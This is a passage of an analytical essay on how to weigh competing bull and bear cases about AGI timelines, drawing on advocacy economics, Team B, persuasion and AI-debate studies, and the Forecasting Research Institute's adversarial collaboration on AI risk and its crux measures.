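Competition can protect that reader if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a bull always wants the reader to expect AGI earlier, a bear always wants the reader to expect it later, and both know all the facts. The bull then gains by disclosing the facts if the reader's date is later than they support, and the bear gains by disclosing them if it is earlier.

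This sometimes happens in the AGI debate. A bull can quote GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and a bear can reply with its much lower score on the standard harness. The reader then has both figures, which anyone can check.

The model fits the overall question much less well. Neither side knows when AGI will arrive, and AI companies know things about unreleased systems that most bears have no way to disclose. Readers also can't verify a claim such as "skill at short tasks will carry over to long ones" as they can a test score. The two sides' interests aren't completely opposed either. Both get more attention if the evidence seems decisive, so neither has much reason to point out that it isn't.

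### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Someone has to find the facts before anyone can disclose them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies how to pay for that search, and a simplified version of its model shows why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator.

An employer is choosing between a bull plan, a bear plan and doing nothing. Each plan needs its own search for evidence, which costs the searcher $1,000 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the employer adopts the plan it supports. If both succeed or both fail, she does nothing. She can't see how hard anyone searched, so she can base pay only on her decision.

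Suppose she hires one investigator, who earns a bonus whenever she adopts either plan. With one search, the investigator earns it 40% of the time. With both, the investigator earns it when exactly one succeeds:

2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%

The second search raises the investigator's chance of earning the bonus by only eight percentage points, because evidence for both plans leaves the employer where she started. To make that search worth $1,000 of effort, the bonus has to be $1,000 ÷ 0.08, or $12,500. The employer then pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 of work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would make the investigator do both.

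Now suppose she hires two advocates, and each earns a bonus only if she adopts their plan. An advocate who searches wins when their search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). An advocate who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about $4,170 is therefore enough, and the employer pays the two advocates a combined $2,000 on average, a third of what the investigator cost.

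This version assumes that effort is hidden, evidence can't be faked, and pay depends on the decision. The last assumption may matter less than it seems, because *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself, and partisans still cost less than impartial agents under those contracts.

Nobody pays AGI writers this way. A bear who fails to convince an undecided reader loses no fee, and may gain more from pleasing people who already agree. But AGI writers do face the neutral investigator's problem. A writer who finds two strong cases that cancel out has a much less striking conclusion to publish than one who concludes "AGI 2027" or "AGI is decades away". So after finding a good case for one side, the writer has little incentive to look hard for the other. This is a reason to have different people research the two cases, even if one person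 then weighs them.

### Why a good case is weak evidence

The employer in this example knows exactly how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Readers of the AGI debate have a harder job, because there is plenty of evidence on both sides and the advocates choose what to show them.

Suppose there are 20 studies. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the bull case if that case is right, and a 40% chance if the bear case is right. Somebody picks five at random, and all five favour the bull case. Each of these results is 1.5 times as probable if the bull case is right as it is if the bear case is right, so together they have a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A reader who gave the bull case a 50% chance beforehand should now give it 88%.

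Now suppose a bull has read all 20 studies and shows the reader five favourable ones. At least five almost certainly exist if the bull case is right, but there is also a 95% chance that they exist if the bear case is right. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, so the reader should move from 50% to 51%. The five studies could be the same ones in both examples, so the reader needs to know how many others the bull left out.

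Skilled writers on both sides would produce persuasive essays whether AGI was three years away or thirty, so the quality of an essay is also very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

An advocate can be more informative when they struggle to find good evidence. If the bull had read all 20 studies and could find only three favourable ones, the reader should become much more bearish. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* models how listeners reason about a speaker with an agenda. The speaker chooses true statements partly to inform the listener and partly to push the listener towards a conclusion, and β measures how much the speaker cares about the second aim. A listener who thinks β is high may treat weak supporting evidence as a sign that the speaker had nothing stronger, and become less convinced.

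A reader can apply this when a bear, writing in late 2026, cites tests of 2025 models as evidence that AI can't do something. Newer models may pass those tests. But nobody may have repeated them, or the bear may not have kept up with the news, so the reader should look for newer results before drawing a conclusion.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Researchers who study group decisions have compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate only has to attack a plan, while dialectical inquiry requires someone to build a second plan on opposite assumptions and the group to debate the two. Comparing bull and bear cases is closer to dialectical inquiry.

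Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods improved group performance compared with taking an expert's advice without built-in conflict.

Outperforming unchallenged advice is fairly weak evidence that opposition itself helps, because a critic usually also brings extra information and makes people spend longer on the problem, and a second neutral adviser might do the same. It is also unclear which method is better. Schweiger and colleagues described earlier comparisons as equivocal and found that the order in which people saw the material might have affected the results. Many of those comparisons used a task in which people learn over repeated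 trials to predict a number from several clues, and AGI forecasters can't learn that way.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had some people discuss a problem with someone who sincerely held a minority view, and others with someone playing devil's advocate. Those who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In related work, Nemeth's team found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt that hearing the objections was enough of a test. These studies measured the solutions and arguments people came up with, so they don't show that sincere dissent makes a forecast more accurate.

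De Dreu and Weingart also cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion. But in their own meta-analysis, teams with more conflict over their work generally performed worse. This may be partly because teams argue more when things are going badly. Still, the finding makes it hard to claim that more disagreement is always better.

A bull who writes both AGI cases is playing devil's advocate in the bear case. A real bear would probably raise better objections, but the result would then depend on which bear is chosen.

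### Team B

The US government tried something similar in 1976. Critics of the CIA thought its analysts were underestimating the Soviet Union, and George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, study the same intelligence and write competing assessments. Nobody set up a panel of people who thought the CIA was too alarmed. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic aims. According to its own report, the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts did.

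Pipes's panel concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested they might have anyway, so a lack of evidence could hardly count against its view.

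In 1989, a CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. On this point, Team B pushed an already too pessimistic CIA further in the wrong direction. The panel's defenders fairly reply that it was mainly assessing what Soviet leaders wanted, which a count of bombers can't settle. But the error over numbers still matters, because policymakers use such forecasts to decide which weapons to build.

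The same thing could easily happen with AGI. Suppose a foundation thinks the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are complacent and asks five well-known bulls to review their forecasts. The bulls will recommend an earlier date, which is predictable because the foundation chose only bulls. Their arguments may still be good, and the foundation can check them one at a time. But to learn which way the experts are wrong, it also needs critics who think 2050 is too early, though giving every critic equal weight would create a false balance. Team B and the CIA also never had to agree in advance on what would prove either of them wrong, as opponents do when they design a test together.

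### What moves an audience

A judge has to decide which advocate to believe, and that choice may depend little on which one is accurate. *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025), a paper on persuasion and accuracy in geopolitical forecasting, starts from the premise that an accurate forecast's value also depends on how people receive it.

People tend to assume that more confident forecasters know more. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who think reflectively considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself was very certain. Forecasters whose confidence varied also seemed more expert. The tone of a flat prediction like "AGI 2027" may therefore impress some readers and put off others.

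A talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much an audience's views can change in an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely attendees thought AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes the danger is extreme, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions at the end.

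About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across the surveys before and after the event. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value, so the median jumped by 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range.

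| How much people said they already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them, but they also had the least knowledge for judging those arguments. The expert result comes from only two people. Attendees also became more confident on average. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs, but a bad argument can make people more confident too.

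The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no control group. Some people may have given a higher answer because they felt it was expected. Nobody can yet check whether 50% or 70% was closer to the truth, so the study measures persuasion but not accuracy. Soares was also the only committed advocate. Kestin asked the other side's questions, much as a devil's advocate would, and the result might have been quite different if Soares had faced someone who thought he was wrong.

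Finding neutral judges is difficult even among specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, which is close to the question that divides the bull and bear cases. On a five-point scale of agreement, AI safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. Answers also clustered, with people who thought AI would remain a tool without goals of its own tending to think that others exaggerated its risks. A panel of academics and a panel of safety researchers would therefore hold very different views before either advocate spoke.

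### When AI writes the cases

Anyone can now ask an AI system to write the bull case, the bear case or both. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive such systems are. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

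The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
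|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, so it can influence what people do as well as what they say in surveys.

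These experiments don't show that AI leads people to better conclusions, because the policy questions had no agreed answer. Nobody in the experiments argued the other side, either. If the same model writes both AGI cases under the same word limit, much of its persuasive advantage may cancel out, though the experiments didn't test this. The greater danger is that one side uses a better model or writes five times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger cases.

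In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters, who were again judging who argued better, gave it 51.2% of the wins. Today's models are much more capable, so this is probably a poor guide to how they would do.

Accuracy is easier to measure when a question has a known answer. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three AI models that diagnosed crop diseases from pictures, debated their diagnoses and could change them. Grok was among the least accurate of the three and changed its diagnosis in only 1.3% of cases. But Qwen, another of the models, cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own diagnosis. The models didn't reliably defer to whichever was right.

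Debate has worked better when the judge could check the debaters' claims. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a long story that the judge hadn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This setup is close to Milgrom and Roberts's ideal, because both debaters had access to the story, argued for opposing answers and could prove that their quotations were genuine.

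A debate about whether Claude Fable 5 really completed 3% of the tasks in AA-Briefcase could meet the same conditions, but one about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 can't, because the debaters don't know the outcome either. Opposing advocates are therefore more likely to help judges assess the separate premises of each case than the date itself.

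## Joint work by people who disagree about AI

Opponents in an adversarial collaboration have to agree on what evidence would change their own minds, whereas advocates try to persuade a judge. The most thorough such collaboration on AI addressed the risk of catastrophe rather than the date of AGI. But the participants also forecast what AI would be able to do, and their answers show how far a disagreement about AI depends on timelines.

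### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The project followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert in the tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a less extreme catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. After months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other much.

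The groups often agreed about AI's near future, which makes their disagreement about extinction harder to explain. For example, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, about three years after the groups made their forecasts. Todd's comparison of later forecasts put the two groups in the same order. This is only one question, though, and a group's error on it doesn't show that its extinction forecast is wrong.

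Some readers thought the tournament hadn't fairly tested persuasion. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. He doubted that they could absorb those arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute's next project gave people much more time on a single question.

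### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

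The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or annual world economic output below $1 trillion.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for questions that might explain why they disagreed. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened on the project's online forum when discussions became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

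| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typing error | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. They might have made the same change without speaking to a sceptic. The study had no comparison group that only followed the news, so the effect of the discussions could be even smaller than the change shown in the table.

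The choice of participants also made persuasion less likely. The sceptics had already taken part in the tournament and remained unconvinced, and many in the concerned group worked on AI safety. At the Harvard talk, the people who knew least about the subject had changed their estimates most. Eight weeks of discussion might move undecided people much further than it moved these 22.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons why the groups kept disagreeing: they might misunderstand each other, or differ in what they expect over the next few years, what they expect in the long run, or how they generally reason about the future.

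### Did they understand each other?

After the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave similar lists. Both groups included, for example, the arguments that killing every human would be hard, that the case for concern was largely theoretical, and that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intended.

The lists didn't match completely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out. The sceptics also thought the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, was a strong argument for concern. The concerned group hardly mentioned this argument, which is about how to act and gives no reason to think the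 dangers are more likely.

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause, but in their conclusion they call it strong. "Moderate" seems right, because listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly easy test. A harder test would be whether outsiders could tell a sceptic's version of the concerned case from one written by someone who believed it. Still, people who had spent dozens of hours on the question and could state most of the opposing arguments remained about 20 percentage points apart, so explaining the arguments again would probably not have helped much.

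### Measuring how much a question matters

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030. A dramatic event can be a poor crux if people are almost certain it won't happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures that account for how likely each answer is.

The measures are easier to follow with an invented example about AGI. A bull and a bear are waiting for the result of a new test of AI:

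| | Bull | Bear |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030, before the test | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that AI passes the test | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 if AI passes | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 if AI fails | 30% | 5% |

The value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. If C is the event that AI passes, then:

value of information = P(C) × D(forecast if C, forecast now) + P(not C) × D(forecast if not C, forecast now)

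D measures the distance between a new forecast p and an old forecast q:

D(p, q) = p × log₁₀(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the right probability, it is how much a forecaster's score improves on average from using p instead of q. The score here is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happens.

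For the bull, moving from 50% to 70% and moving from 50% to 30% both give a distance of about 0.036, so the value of information is also about 0.036. The bull's maximum for any question is 0.301, the value of learning for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2030, so the test provides 12% of the maximum. For the bear, the value is 0.019 out of a possible 0.141, or 14%.

The value of information can help people decide which tests to run because, unlike a likelihood ratio, it accounts for how likely each result is.

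The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The measure gives small probabilities much more weight than squaring the differences would, but it still scores the move from 15% to 18% nearly nine times as high as the move from 0.1% to 0.2%. Percentages of each person's maximum therefore give a better comparison between the sceptics and the concerned group.

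The other measure, the value of discrimination, shows how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − (P × disagreement if C + (1 − P) × disagreement if not C)

The disagreement between forecasts a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to:

disagreement = (a − b) × log₁₀(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

P combines the two people's chances of C by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The bull's odds of a pass are 1 and the bear's are 0.25, so the combined odds are 0.5, a probability of one third. The bull and the bear have a disagreement of 0.382 now, 0.294 if AI passes and 0.228 if it fails:

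0.382 − (⅓ × 0.294 + ⅔ × 0.228) ≈ 0.13

The test would remove about 35% of their disagreement on average. A negative percentage would mean that they expected the answer to drive them further apart. This happens when one of them thinks the question is important and the other thinks it is irrelevant.

### What could be settled by 2030

The researchers and participants proposed about 250 ideas for questions. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more developed questions. The question with the most potential to bring the groups closer together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the quick and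 the longer versions of the question.

For a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 percentage points apart now. They would be about 30.3 points apart if METR found the abilities and 19.2 if it didn't. Their combined probability of a positive finding is 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points:

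0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%. The study's headline result, that one of its best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap, comes from this figure.

Blake and Yael would move closer together only if METR found nothing, because Yael would then worry less. The same was true of the groups as a whole. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but the median sceptic gave that finding a 1% chance, so the possible increase carried little weight.

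Part of this result follows from the rules of probability. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think they are more than 10% likely to raise that forecast to 1% later, because those cases alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. A person with a very low forecast must therefore expect to change it very little, even if they are fully open to evidence. They could still be wrong about which evidence will turn up. When the researchers recalculated the value of the METR question using the concerned group's estimate of the chance of a positive finding, its value to the median sceptic rose about 120-fold.

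Other questions mattered to only one side. This table gives the median value of information for several of them, as a percentage of each person's maximum:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 0% | 2.43% |
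| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| METR finds the three abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters think a technology capable of causing extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. This can be reasonable, because a careful forecaster who changes their view has probably seen something important. But it means that questions about such changes are poor at settling disputes. The question about alignment researchers was the worst at producing agreement, and its answer would be expected to widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%. If the researchers didn't become less worried, the concerned participant would become more worried, while the sceptic would ignore the result either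 way.

The tables may understate what people could learn by 2030. Participants differed over which questions mattered, and the median value of each person's own best question was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Nobody asked participants how their forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together. Ten questions that each close 5% of a gap might together close much more of it, or hardly more than 5% if they all depend on the same underlying development.

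The conditional forecasts also look unreliable. Participants answered two similar questions about how their forecasts would change if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second disaster worse than the first. When they spent ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. They may have decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because political interest in AI was growing. A list of cruxes is less useful if people can't predict what will change their minds.

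### Different expectations for the long run

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. This definition of "powerful AI" is close to most definitions of AGI, although it requires more than 60% of a panel of economists to agree that AI has reached that level.

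The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and hold at least as much power over humans as humans held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

Neither year is a forecast of AGI, so someone could expect AGI in 2050, as the institute's expert panel did in 2026, and still agree with the sceptics about 2450. The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Even an AI that did 95% of cognitive work might leave many important tasks to people. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control over resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance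 that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

Some of their other forecasts say more about timelines:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% |
| By 2030, AI with suitable robotic hardware can assemble a complex model car from instructions | 5% | 20% |
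| By 2030, the computing power needed to match the best result on a major benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% |
| By 2030, an AI writes and deploys software better at writing AI, without being asked | 2% | 10% |
| By 2070, the world economy grows by more than 15% in one year | 2% | 43% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about programming. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would then improve itself quickly and transform the economy, which is the fourth premise of the bull case. The most bullish sceptic's figure for economic growth (11%) was below that of the least bullish concerned participant (15%). A bull and a bear with a similar disagreement about AGI would learn little from another year of progress in coding, because both expect it.

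Agreeing about growth wouldn't make people agree about risk either. If the economy grew by 15% in a year, ten participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

The groups were much closer when they considered a wider range of harms over a longer period. The researchers asked about extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI causing a severe fall in human well-being:

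| When one of these happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is the median of a separate set of answers. The median sceptic gave these harms a 30% chance over 1,000 years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI might do serious damage. This is good evidence that timelines matter to the debate about risk, but nobody has a track record of forecasting events several centuries away, and many participants said their long-term answers were very uncertain.

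### Different ways of reasoning

The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that reality rarely follows a detailed theory. The concerned group thought AI might change the world too much for past events to be a good guide. They also pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, had often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

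One participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described this as people treating different outcomes as the default. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplies their probabilities and gets a small chance of extinction. A concerned person does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gets a small chance of survival. Both can commit the multiple-stage fallacy, but in opposite directions, as bears and bulls can with timelines.

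Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this is a general difference in reasoning only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, its members might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that the concerned group needed longer arguments because it was predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic could simply say that nothing like it had ever happened. The study can't show which explanation is right because its questions covered only AI.

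The explanation based on ways of reasoning is therefore the least certain of the four. The researchers inferred it mainly from what people wrote and didn't measure it separately. But it fits the finding that each group trusted its own experts most, and it would help explain why the sceptics asked for demonstrations when the concerned group offered theories.

### Scientists who worked with their opponents

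Scientists in other fields have also tried working with their opponents, usually by designing an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the answers of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, whose subjects included regret, memory and political prejudice. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

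Many scholars who answered "complicated" described progress that a yes or no would have left out. Some had learned that the two theories worked under different conditions. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had partly caused the conflicting results. Another scholar said the two sides had agreed in advance on what a good study looked like, instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected.

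But none of the 29 said that the results had favoured their opponent's theory more than their own. Five said their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. The 29 were unlikely to have all been on the stronger side, so some were probably still judging the evidence in their own favour, even after helping to design the study. Scholars whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer.

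The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and all those who replied came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one. The survey relied on people's memories and didn't record anyone's beliefs before and after their project. Most respondents rated the work better than their other research and none rated it worse, but they were judging their own papers. Tetlock, an advocate of the method, helped write both this survey and the report on AI risk.

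Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of those were hesitant. Serious conflict was rare, partly because neutral arbiters helped settle disputes. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so her sympathies couldn't affect the results.

The 34% isn't directly comparable to the tiny change among the AI sceptics, because the scholars had new experimental results to consider, whereas the AI participants had mostly arguments and had to wait until 2030 for the answers to their best questions. Experimenters can also discover that each theory is right in different circumstances. A bull and a bear can't both be right about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, but they could both be partly right about a premise. For example, they might find that training on checkable tasks improves performance on some kinds of office work and not others.

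A collaboration on AGI timelines would have two advantages over the project on catastrophe. Events before 2030 could provide a lot of evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, but only limited evidence about a risk that runs until 2100. The participants' forecasts would also be less extreme, so a single test could change them more. A bear who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance can expect to learn much more from one test than a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance. The most useful question would be one on which the two sides predict different results but agree about what each result would mean.

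## How to keep the two cases even-handed

A comparison of bull and bear cases is even-handed if both sides get the same definition of AGI, the same deadline, the same standard of evidence and the same chance to answer objections. One case may still turn out much stronger than the other, so a writer who follows these rules could conclude that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 5%, or 90%.

### False balance

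False balance means presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can make audiences doubt a scientific consensus, and gives news coverage of climate change and COVID-19 as examples.

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether telling readers how many experts are on each side solves the problem. About 400 people learned how a panel of leading economists had answered a question. Some saw only the percentages, while others also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

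On one question, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. On questions this one-sided, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On questions that divided the economists, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on jobs, the comments made little difference.

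Koehler found the same problem with film reviews. People saw how many good, mixed and bad reviews each of ten films had received, and estimated its overall score. Those who also read the most positive and most negative excerpts were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment and 0.6 in a third, where people had to rate each excerpt first, so paying more attention to the excerpts may have made the problem worse. These experiments measured people's estimates of the critics' opinions, not their own opinions of the films.

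A critic could reasonably object that giving the bull and bear cases equal space makes the weaker one look stronger than it is. Koehler's results support this objection when experts mostly agree, but experts don't mostly agree about AGI by 2030. The danger is greater for individual premises. Giving a premise and its denial equal space misleads readers in the bears' favour if the premise is that AI has become much better at programming since 2024, and in the bulls' favour if it is that AI already matches good scientists at original research.

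Applying the same rules to both cases also doesn't require giving them equal space. If one side has fewer good arguments, its case should be shorter. The writer should state the strength of the evidence for each claim alongside it, and publish a probability so that readers know which case the writer finds weaker. This probably reduces false balance without eliminating it. Koehler's participants were still misled even though they had exact figures. But in research on climate reporting described by Northwestern University, stating the expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers.

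### How a comparison becomes lopsided

**Definitions.** *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an early 2025 essay by the technology writer Steve Newman, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. If a bull predicts AGI by 2032 using OpenAI's definition and a bear predicts no AGI by then using Newman's, both could be right. A single writer can also mix definitions, by defining AGI as AI that can do office work and then listing the clumsiness of robots as a reason for doubt.

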